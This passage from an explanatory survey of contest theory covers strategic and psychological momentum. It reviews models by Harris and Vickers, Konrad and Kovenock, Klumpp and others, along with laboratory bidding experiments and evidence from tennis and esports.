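*On the Trail of Lost Pennies* gives Harris and Vickers's solution for a line without a tied position, where the ratio starts at √2 and then doubles. If the line has a tied position, the ratio is 1 there and then 2, 4, 8 and so on. The table shows the solution at margin 3 with a prize of 1.

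| Lead | Leader's effort rate | Follower's effort rate | Leader wins the battle | Follower wins the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.080 | 66.7% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 80.0% | 3.8% |

The leader's effort stays the same after the first battle breaks the tie, then falls with each later win. Momentum is weaker than in the worked example, where a player who is one battle behind wins only 9.5% of contests when the required lead is three.

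Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gives a clear reason why the leader works harder. With two battles left, a leader who stays ahead avoids a hard final battle between level players, but a follower who catches up must still fight it. Rasmusen abandoned the paper, and according to its notes a crucial proof for longer contests is flawed, but the two-battle argument doesn't depend on that proof.

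Harris and Vickers's second model is a race to a fixed number of wins, which they call two-dimensional because the position depends on both players' totals. They find the same results under certain conditions. With quadratic costs, the winner of the first battle in a best of three wins the second 60% of the time, compared with 67% in a tug-of-war with margin 2. If the follower evens the score in a best of three, one more battle decides the contest, and the players together keep two-thirds of the prize after effort costs. In the tug-of-war they may have to break several ties, so they keep only 48%. The follower's success therefore reduces their combined payoff less in the race, which makes the leader's advantage smaller.

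Some results for the race were harder to explain. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* reports that in numerical solutions, effort swings sharply up and down as the number of wins both players need rises from 1 to 10.

### When the firms earn profits along the way

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) ask whether the gap between two firms tends to grow when they earn profits while they compete. According to Klumpp, the tug-of-war is the special case in which the firms earn nothing until one has driven the other out of the market.

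Budd and colleagues find that competition tends to move in the direction where the firms' combined payoff, which includes their combined profit, is higher. Suppose a single battle under the lottery rule settles the market for good. If the leader wins, it becomes a monopolist with profits worth 1. If the follower wins, the firms share the market, and price competition leaves each with 0.4. The leader's stake is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.4, so the leader wins 60% of the time. If the firms instead sell to different customers and each earns 0.6 when they share the market, the stakes reverse and the follower wins 60% of the time.

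Effort costs also affect the combined payoff. Reaching either end of the line removes the need for further effort, which gives the leader a reason to press on. But expectations can give the follower the stronger incentive. For example, if both firms expect to compete hard when the gap is wide, a wide gap lowers both firms' payoffs, and the follower has more to gain from closing it. Numerical simulations by Budd and colleagues show that such self-reinforcing patterns can make the follower work harder even when all the other effects favor the leader. The standstill in Agastya and McAfee's tug-of-war is similar, because a player who falls behind works hard to restore a tie in which neither exerts effort.

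A firm may also care about when the next battle ends. Rasmusen describes a 1985 model by Reinganum in which the incumbent does less research than its rivals. A new technology would bring the same revenue to whichever firm discovered it, but the incumbent would lose the revenue from its old technology. The incumbent therefore has less reason to hurry, and having won the last battle makes it less likely to win the next.

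### Early primaries

In *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, Klumpp and Polborn (2006) apply the race model to US presidential primaries, which states hold one after another. Candidates can spend money on campaigning to improve their chances in each state. They spend heavily in the first state, and its winner then has more reason than the loser to spend in the next.

This can concentrate spending in the early battles. With the worked example's battle rule and costs, the first battle of a best of five accounts for 55% of expected total effort, and the first two for 78%. In *The economics of election*, Carol Clark (2008) reports Klumpp's observation that candidates tend to spend up to 75% of their campaign budgets before the Iowa and New Hampshire contests. The 78% and 75% figures are close partly by luck, since a nomination involves many more contests and often more than two candidates.

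Clark also reports that winners of the New Hampshire primary have historically had a 60% chance of winning the nomination. That doesn't establish momentum, because a candidate who is strong to begin with is more likely to win both.

Klumpp and Polborn suggest that parties may hold primaries in sequence because expected spending is lower than if every state voted at once. Spending is lower because an early defeat discourages the loser. A sequence is also more likely to select the more effective campaigner, if there is one. Konrad (2010) identifies the same discouragement effect in tugs-of-war, elimination contests and fights over incumbency in *Dynamic Contests*, and points out that it may cause violent conflict in the early rounds.

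### Prizes for single battles

A candidate who has little chance of the nomination may still want to win the next state. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) allows for this with a race under the all-pay rule in which each battle has its own prize. Without battle prizes, equal players fight only the first battle, as in the all-pay tug-of-war.

A battle prize adds the same amount to both players' stakes, which brings the ratio of the stakes closer to 1 without changing the difference between them. The table shows equal players competing for an overall prize of 1 and a prize of 0.1 per battle.

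| Score | Leader's stake | Follower's stake | Leader wins the battle | Average combined effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 1.10 |
| One ahead | 1.1 | 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.05 |
| Two or more ahead | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.10 |

Momentum is very strong when a player is one battle ahead and disappears when the lead is larger. A player who is two battles ahead can lose one and still be in a very strong position, so both players fight only for the battle prize.

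Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a player who is far behind may still have a considerable chance of catching up and winning the final prize. However, the leader is much safer in the contest as a whole than in its individual battles. A player who is 0–2 down in a best of five wins the next battle half the time, but then has only a 4.5% chance of leveling the score and an even chance in the decider, so the overall chance of a comeback is about 1.1%. Even if each battle prize is as large as the overall prize, that chance is only 6.3%, compared with 12.5% if every battle were a coin flip.

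When a contest becomes level again, both players fight as hard as they did at the start, because they cannot recover their past effort. A best-of-five contest can be level at 0–0, 1–1 and 2–2. If it is level all three times, effort in those three battles alone averages 3.3 in total, more than three times the overall prize. Konrad and Kovenock use this to explain why wars can be so wasteful, although in this example only 0.2% of contests are level three times.

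With unequal players, the score alone doesn't show who has the advantage. If there are no battle prizes, A has the advantage whenever A's prize times the number of wins B still needs exceeds B's prize times the number of wins A still needs. Suppose the prizes are 2 for A and 1 for B, and A is 0–2 down in a race to five wins. Because 2 × 3 exceeds 1 × 5, A still has the advantage and wins the next battle 75% of the time.

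### Last stands

Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, adds discounting and a losing penalty to a race model, as Agastya and McAfee did for the tug-of-war. The follower makes a last stand to postpone defeat, and the leader defends the lead if it is threatened.

A best of five under the all-pay rule shows how this works. Let the prize be 1 and the discount factor 0.9.

| Penalty for losing | Follower wins the battle at 1–2 | Follower wins the battle at 0–2 |
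|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 45.5% |

The follower's stake is the same at 2–0 and 2–1, because a win at either score delays the threat of defeat by one battle. The leader has much less at stake at 2–0 than at 2–1, where another loss would level the contest. If the penalty is more than ten times the prize, the follower has more at stake than the leader at 2–0 and is the favorite to win the next battle.

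The follower's last stand rarely wins such a short race. With a penalty of 5, a player who is down 0–2 wins the contest about 1% of the time. In his general analysis, Gelder finds that neck-and-neck races are common when the penalty is large relative to the prize, and that landslides occur when the prize is relatively large.

### Budgets that have no other use

Strategic momentum disappears if players have nothing to gain by saving effort. In the fixed-budget tug-of-war that Klumpp analyzed in 2021, unspent budget is worthless. In one example, two startups whose founders care only about winning use investors' money to compete for local markets. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so their combined value is the same whoever wins a battle, and both have equal stakes in it at every lead.

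In equilibrium, both players spend the same fraction of their remaining budgets in each battle, so the ratio of their budgets and their chances of winning a battle never change. The fraction is 1 divided by the number of battles they would expect to remain if the lead were reversed. With equal budgets and a required lead of three, they spend one-ninth of their remaining budgets at a tie, one-eighth when one player leads by one, and one-fifth when one leads by two. A player who is one behind wins one contest in three, the same as if each battle were decided by a coin flip.

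Suppose instead that A has twice B's budget and the Tullock exponent is 1/2. A then has a 59% chance of winning each battle and, from a tie, a 74% chance of winning the contest. Each player spends 12% of its remaining budget at a tie, 17% when A is two ahead and 27% when B is two ahead. A's chance of winning is the same in every battle, although a spectator who saw A win several in a row might call it momentum.

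Klumpp checked numerically that this is an equilibrium for exponents of 1/2 or less, so the result applies to fairly noisy battles. When effort has more influence on who wins a battle, the pattern can fail near the end of the contest. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* explains that a player may then prefer to spend the whole remaining budget on a single battle.

### Risky attempts to catch up

A player who is behind can also gamble. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies a race in which two players pay a constant cost to stay in, and a player who quits cannot return. Only the player who is ahead can win, and the win comes at a random moment. Each player can choose a method that makes steady progress or a risky one whose progress fluctuates.

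The follower always chooses the risky method, however low its average return. The follower loses little from bad luck, because it can quit, and good luck could put it in the lead. The leader has more to lose from a setback than to gain from a longer lead, so it chooses the risky method only if that method is faster on average. If the method is only moderately faster, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to quitting, to push the follower out.

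Once the gap reaches a certain size, the follower quits. If the risky method is as fast on average as the safe one, solving the model gives this cutoff:

k* = σ/√(2(r + λ)) · arcosh[(φ + √(φ² + 8))/4]

Here σ measures the size of the fluctuations, r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which the leader wins. The ratio φ is the leader's expected winnings per unit of time divided by the cost of staying in. If σ is 1, r + λ is 0.5 and φ is 2, the follower quits when it is 0.83 behind, where 1 is the distance that steady progress covers in one unit of time. If φ rises to 10, the follower quits when it is 2.31 behind.

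Until the gap reaches the cutoff, it is as likely to shrink as to grow, so the leader has no momentum in making progress. Once the gap reaches the cutoff, the contest is effectively over. The cutoff is proportional to σ, so as the fluctuations disappear, even the slightest lead becomes decisive, as in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

The table matches each model's main assumption to the momentum it predicts.

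| Model | Assumption behind the result | Predicted momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, first model | The leader can't fall behind while it keeps working | Total, from the smallest lead |
| *Racing with Uncertainty* | Battles involve luck, effort is costly and only the final prize counts | Grows with the lead |
| Budd and colleagues | Firms earn profits while they compete | Favors the direction in which the combined payoff rises |
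| Klumpp and Polborn | Campaigning is costly and states vote in sequence | Favors the winner of the first state |
| Konrad and Kovenock | Each battle has its own prize, under the all-pay rule | Strong at a lead of one, absent at larger leads |
| Gelder | Losing brings a penalty, and delay makes it smaller | Weakens when the follower makes a last stand |
| Klumpp | Unspent budgets are worthless | None |
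| Liu | The follower can take risks or quit | Total once the follower quits, weak or absent before then if the risky method is about as fast as the safe one |

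## What experiments and sports data show

A player who wins one battle often wins the next, but this is weak evidence for the theory because it has other possible explanations. The first win may have changed the stakes (strategic momentum) or confidence (psychological momentum), or it may have changed nothing and the winner is the stronger player. For example, if one player wins 65% of battles regardless of the score, the winner of the first battle also wins the second 54.5% of the time.

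Laboratory experiments can largely remove differences in skill by having people bid money for battles. The experimenter also sets the stakes and sees every bid. Sports researchers can't set the stakes and rarely observe effort, so they have to find players of equal strength, or points that nearly went the other way.

### Bids in a laboratory tug-of-war

In *Tug-of-War in the Laboratory*, Deck and Sheremeta (2015) report what they believe is the first tug-of-war experiment. They based it on Konrad and Kovenock's all-pay model, in which equal players fight only the first battle and the loser then gives up.

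Subjects often bid less in the first battle than the model predicts, and more in later battles. Bids also tended to rise as a contest went on.

The low first bids are consistent with the high later ones. Suppose that a tie is worth nothing, and that at margin 2 the leader spends 0.1 on the next battle and still loses it a quarter of the time. The lead is then worth 0.65, not almost the whole prize of 1 as in the model, so players should bid less for it. This doesn't explain why followers keep fighting. Deck and Sheremeta discuss possible explanations based on motives or mistakes that the standard model leaves out.

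The rise in bids over time is harder to interpret. A contest lasts longer when the follower keeps winning battles, which is more likely if both players bid heavily. Average bids can therefore be higher in later battles even if no individual raises their bids.

The experiment also tested the effect of the margin. In the all-pay model, a larger margin matters only because it delays the prize. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, raising the margin from 2 to 3 lowers the highest bid in the first battle from 0.81 to 0.73. Making the prize 10% smaller has the same effect, and so does cutting the discount factor to 0.854 at margin 2. Deck and Sheremeta compared three such changes with equal predicted effects and found that the larger margin reduced bids the most. Subjects who expect to fight for every extra step have a further reason to bid less when the margin grows.

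The result supports the predicted direction of the margin effect, but not its size. It contradicts the model's main prediction, that fighting stops after one battle.

### Would noisier battles explain the bids?

Karagözoğlu and colleagues reply that followers don't need unusual motives to keep fighting if luck plays a part in every battle.

This does not explain why bids rise over time. In their model, effort depends only on the current lead, so it should be the same at a tie after ten battles as at the tie at the start.

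The reply also depends on the model's quadratic costs, since followers cut their effort far more when costs are linear. Money bids have linear costs, because each extra dollar bid costs a dollar. With linear costs, the lottery rule doesn't match the margin result either. Raising the margin from 2 to 3 lowers effort at a tie by about 1%, whereas cutting the prize by 10% lowers it by 10%.

A more basic difficulty is that luck in the battles can't explain bids in a contest where the higher bid always wins.

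An experiment with both the all-pay and lottery rules suggests that noise isn't the main reason followers persist. Zou and Cai, in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, recruited 120 people at Virginia Tech to compete in groups of three or six for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. The first player to win two battles took the prize. Everyone played 12 contests under each rule, with new opponents each time. The table gives average bids in the groups of three.

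| Battle and position | All-pay, predicted | All-pay, observed | Lottery, predicted | Lottery, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First battle | 334 | 230 | 140 | 228 |
| Second battle, one win | 1 | 344 | 154 | 300 |
| Second battle, no wins | 0 | 254 | 31 | 207 |
| Third battle, one win | 500 | 383 | 250 | 278 |
| Third battle, no wins | 0 | 159 | 0 | 164 |

Under the all-pay rule, bids in the first two battles followed the same pattern as in Deck and Sheremeta's experiment, low at the start and high afterwards. In the second battle, players without a win bid more under the all-pay rule than under the lottery rule, although the theory predicts they would give up completely. In the first battle, average bids were almost the same under both rules, although the predicted bids differ by a factor of more than two.

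Judging by the average losses, each group of three spent about 2,150 tokens per contest under the all-pay rule and 1,850 under the lottery rule, for a prize of 1,000.

The winner of the first battle still had an advantage. With three players and the lottery rule, that player won 71% of contests. The same player would have won 86% if everyone had bid as predicted, and 63% if every battle had been decided at random. The advantage was therefore much smaller than predicted. Some of it may also come from heavy bidding rather than the lead, since people who bid heavily in every battle are more likely to win the first one.

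### A patent race with ten steps

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2001) tested the theory of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes. Two players competed to be the first to win ten rounds.

Leaders invested more than followers only when the follower was far behind. Investment mostly did not change with the gap in the way predicted. The race also did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened, although it should if a distant follower gives up.

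Zizzo found that investment generally rose with progress in the race, for reasons the theory doesn't explain. Tied players did invest more when they were nearer the end, as the theory predicts, but this may only reflect that general rise. The experiment therefore offers little support even for the direction of the predicted effects.

The design may have contributed to this result. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, point out that Zizzo's subjects had limited budgets, so they also had to decide how to spread their money over the rounds. In Klumpp's model, where unspent budget is worthless, equal players spend equally at every lead. Subjects who treated their budget as money to use up would have had little reason to spend more when ahead.

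### Separating stakes from confidence

Mago and colleagues gave their subjects enough money so that budgets would not limit their bids, and used a shorter contest, a best of three. The 108 subjects, all undergraduates at Chapman University, each played 20 contests against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. The prize was 100 francs, an experimental currency worth four US cents per franc. Subjects could bid from 0 to 100 francs in each battle.

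One group of subjects played a best-of-three contest under the same rules as the worked example, with the lottery rule and no prizes for single battles. A second group also received 25 francs for each battle won. A third group received the same battle prize but played with a Tullock exponent of 0.4, which gave bids less influence on who won.

The experimenters chose the third group's numbers to give the leader and the follower the same stake in the second battle, so if the leader still bids more, unequal stakes can't be the reason. A player who wins a deciding battle receives 125 francs, including the battle prize. With an exponent of 0.4, each player expects to keep 40% of that after subtracting effort, or 50 francs. The leader therefore gets 125 by winning the second battle and a deciding battle worth 50 by losing it, a stake of 75. The follower gets 25 at once plus a deciding battle worth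 50 by winning, and nothing by losing, which is also a stake of 75.

The table gives the predicted figure followed by the observed one.

| | No battle prize, exponent 1 | Battle prize, exponent 1 | Battle prize, exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the first battle | 16.4 / 22.2 | 21.2 / 27.2 | 7.5 / 22.3 |
| Leader's effort in the second | 14.1 / 28.5 | 22.0 / 37.0 | 7.5 / 24.4 |
| Follower's effort in the second | 4.7 / 23.5 | 13.2 / 28.1 | 7.5 / 23.3 |
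| Effort in the third, by the winner of the second | 25.0 / 33.2 | 31.3 / 40.6 | 12.5 / 25.3 |
| Effort in the third, by the loser of the second | 25.0 / 31.7 | 31.3 / 38.1 | 12.5 / 24.3 |
| Leader wins the second battle | 75% / 61% | 63% / 58% | 50% / 51% |
| Expected effort per player | 32.0 / 60.8 | 50.5 / 76.3 | 21.3 / 58.2 |

(The paper's text swaps the second-battle bids of the first two groups, but only the version in its table agrees with the reported totals.)

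Leaders bid significantly more than followers in the second battle when the exponent was 1. When the stakes were equal, the difference was about one franc and not significant. In the third battle, where the stakes were equal in all three groups, the player who had just won bid only slightly more than the player who had just lost, and these differences weren't significant either. Mago and colleagues conclude that the momentum in their experiment was strategic and not psychological.

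A small psychological effect remains possible, because the winner of the previous battle bid 4% to 7% more in the third battle in every group. Under the lottery rule, this would raise that player's chance of winning to less than 52%. Winning one contest also had no significant effect on a subject's first bid in the next.

The conclusion about strategic momentum has a weakness, because people who bid heavily are more likely to win the first battle and would probably have bid heavily in the second anyway. The statistical analysis allows for each subject's usual level of bidding, but not necessarily for a subject's decision to bid more in one contest. This is less of a problem in the third group, where bids have less effect on who wins. A subject who bids twice as much as the opponent wins only 57% of battles with that group's exponent of 0.4, compared with 67% with an exponent of 1. Part of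 the difference between the groups could therefore come from who wins the first battle rather than from how winning changes the stakes.

The effect is much smaller than predicted. Without battle prizes, the leader should win the second battle 75% of the time, 25 percentage points above an even chance, but the observed advantage was 11 points. If the deciding battle is even, the winner of the first battle then wins the contest about 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% in theory and 75% if every battle were a coin flip.

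The discouragement effect explains most of the gap. Followers were predicted to cut their effort from 16.4 to 4.7 after losing the first battle, but they raised it from 22.2 to 23.5. Leaders raised theirs by more, so losing discouraged followers only relative to leaders.

### Why people spend so much

In the group without battle prizes, the two players together spent about 122 francs on a prize of 100, compared with a prediction of 64. Spending fell with experience but was still significantly above the prediction in the last five contests.

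No equilibrium between players who care only about their expected money can produce such a loss, since either could do better by never bidding. Mago and colleagues discuss several explanations from other research: subjects may make mistakes, overestimate small chances of winning, or want to beat their opponent as well as earn money. In a single two-player contest under the lottery rule, one model of this desire to win predicts twice the standard effort. That is close to the overspending in the group without battle prizes, but the other groups spent about 1.5 and 2.7 times the standard prediction.

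Another possibility is that people enjoy winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about half the subjects paid to compete for a prize of zero.

Subjects may value winning a battle in addition to any money they receive, and the theory can treat this value as a battle prize. In the group without battle prizes, a value of 30 francs, chosen to fit the third battle, gives a predicted effort of 22.3 in the first battle and predicts that the leader wins the second battle 61% of the time. Both predictions match the observed figures almost exactly. Adding the same 30 francs to the real battle prize of 25 in the other group gives predicted efforts of 27.7 in the first battle and 38.8 in the third, close to the observed averages of 27.2 and 39.4.

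The calculation is less accurate elsewhere. In the group without battle prizes, it predicts second-battle efforts of 23.2 for the leader and 14.9 for the follower, both well below what subjects spent. With an exponent of 0.4, it predicts an effort of 15.5 in the third battle, but subjects spent about 25. Enjoyment of winning could explain much of the persistence under the lottery rule, but people also seem to respond too little when bids have less influence.

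Mago and colleagues also suggest that past spending leads people to spend more. Subjects who had spent more in the first two battles also spent more in the third, although that money was already gone. The same effect could help explain the rising bids in the tug-of-war, but the pattern could equally mean that some people bid heavily throughout.

Individual differences were large. Without battle prizes, subjects' average total effort ranged from 11 to 128 francs, against a prediction of 32. With an exponent of 1, women spent more than men, and more risk-averse subjects spent less. Equal money prizes therefore don't make two subjects equal players in the theory's sense. This matters most at margins of 3 or more, where the equilibrium is very sensitive to small differences between players. Subjects facing anonymous opponents can't know about these differences, so they are unlikely to coordinate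 on that equilibrium.

Overspending can also undo the saving that Klumpp and Polborn expect from holding primaries in sequence. Mago and Sheremeta (2017) found that the winner of the first battle gained an advantage, but subjects spent significantly more on sequential battles than on simultaneous ones.

In a 2018 survey of contest experiments, Sheremeta concludes that most predictions about the direction of effects, including the discouragement effect, hold up despite overbidding. Zizzo's race is a partial exception. The predicted amounts of spending are much less reliable, and the leads in the worked example are so safe only because the followers spend so little.

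### Tennis matches between equal players

Professional players compete for much larger prizes than laboratory subjects and have far more practice. Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, studied best-of-three tennis matches, using betting odds to identify opponents of equal skill. If the winner of the first set has more at stake in the second, matches should end in two sets more often than in three. If a match reaches a third set, the players should be equally likely to win it. The data supported both predictions.

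Betting odds, however, reflect what people know before a match, and one player may turn out to be in better form on the day. Suppose two players look equal, but one of them will win each set with probability 65%, and it is equally likely to be either player. The match then ends in two sets 54.5% of the time, even without momentum. The third set still looks even, because after the players split the first two sets, each is equally likely to be the one in better form. Hidden differences in form therefore produce both patterns that Malueg and Yates found.

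Tennis Abstract's *A Quick Look at the Odds of Three-Setters* compares tour-level matches from 2014 with a model that treats sets as independent. The model predicted that 44% of matches would go to a third set, over 20% more than actually did, so the true share was below 37%. The article offers two possible explanations and suggests that both play a part. Winning the first set may help a player win the second, or the gap between players on the day may be larger than their records suggest. If all matches were alike and the sets independent, the favorite would have to win about 76% of sets, rather than the 67% implied by the model's forecast, to produce so few third sets.

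The tennis results are in the direction we would expect from strategic momentum, but they don't separate it from other possible causes. They also provide little evidence about effort, which Malueg and Yates had to infer from who won.

### Points decided by a few centimeters

A better way to remove the effect of differences in ability is to compare points that could easily have gone either way. *Does Success Breed Success?* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) uses shots in professional tennis that landed very close to a line. Whether such a ball lands in or out is largely luck, but it has a large effect on who wins the point. If the players this luck favors also do better on the next point, the earlier success probably caused the improvement.

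An earlier version, *Does success breed success?*, describes the data as point-by-point ball tracking from matches between 2005 and 2009. According to Oxera's *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, the analysis of men's matches kept only bounces between 1 and 6 cm from a line. Oxera says the 6 cm limit was based on the assumption that players who can place a ball that close are of similar ability. It says closer balls were excluded because a player whose shot lands barely out doesn't automatically lose the point.

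Gauriot and Page found that winning a point raises a man's chance of winning the next one, but they found no such effect for women. In the earlier version of their paper, they called the men's effect substantial and suggested that men and women may react differently to incentives.

This is stronger evidence than the share of two-set matches, because a player's form on the day should hardly affect whether a ball lands 2 cm inside a line or 2 cm outside it. But a lucky bounce changes both the score and the players' mood. Gauriot and Page say that the men's results are compatible with a reaction to unequal stakes, not that stakes are the cause. The women's results are hard to explain by strategy alone, because winning a point changes the score in the same way for women.

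#### What deuce could add

The points after deuce would allow a closer test of the tug-of-war. If a server wins 60% of points whatever the score, 48% of deuces lead to another deuce two points later. In the worked example, only 18.6% of ties lead back to a tie. So if professional players behave like the players in the example, repeated deuces should be rare.

The share of repeated deuces depends on the server's strength as well as on momentum, so it would be better to compare how often the same server wins the point, within the same match, when the server has the advantage and when the opponent has it. Both kinds of point are served from the same side of the court. If there is strategic momentum, the server should win more of the points played with the advantage. Confidence could produce the same difference, so this test would measure momentum without identifying its cause.

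### Looking for confidence directly

Other researchers have tried to change players' mood or stakes one at a time. Gómez Seeber, in *Momentum-stopping*, used technical timeouts in professional matches of the video game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. A timeout leaves the score unchanged, so it shouldn't affect strategic momentum, but a winning team with strong momentum was 13 percentage points more likely to lose after one. This large effect supports psychological momentum if the timeout mainly interrupts a team's confidence or rhythm. However, a break may also give the losing team time to change its tactics.

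Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) ran a laboratory experiment in which subjects performed a real task in a best-of-three contest. They used random variation in early success to measure its effect, and found that it improved later performance for reasons beyond the change in stakes. Kubitz, Page and Wan tested for momentum where players had no strategic reason for it, and concluded that standard contest models don't fully capture how people behave in competition.

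These findings needn't contradict those of Mago and colleagues, whose subjects only had to type in a bid. Confidence can't make a bid of 20 francs more effective, but it may help someone concentrate on a task or hit a difficult shot. Mago and colleagues avoided real tasks because fatigue, boredom and excitement would have made it harder to isolate the effect of stakes. Their result is therefore most informative about contests in which effort means spending money, such as research races and lobbying, and less so about sports.
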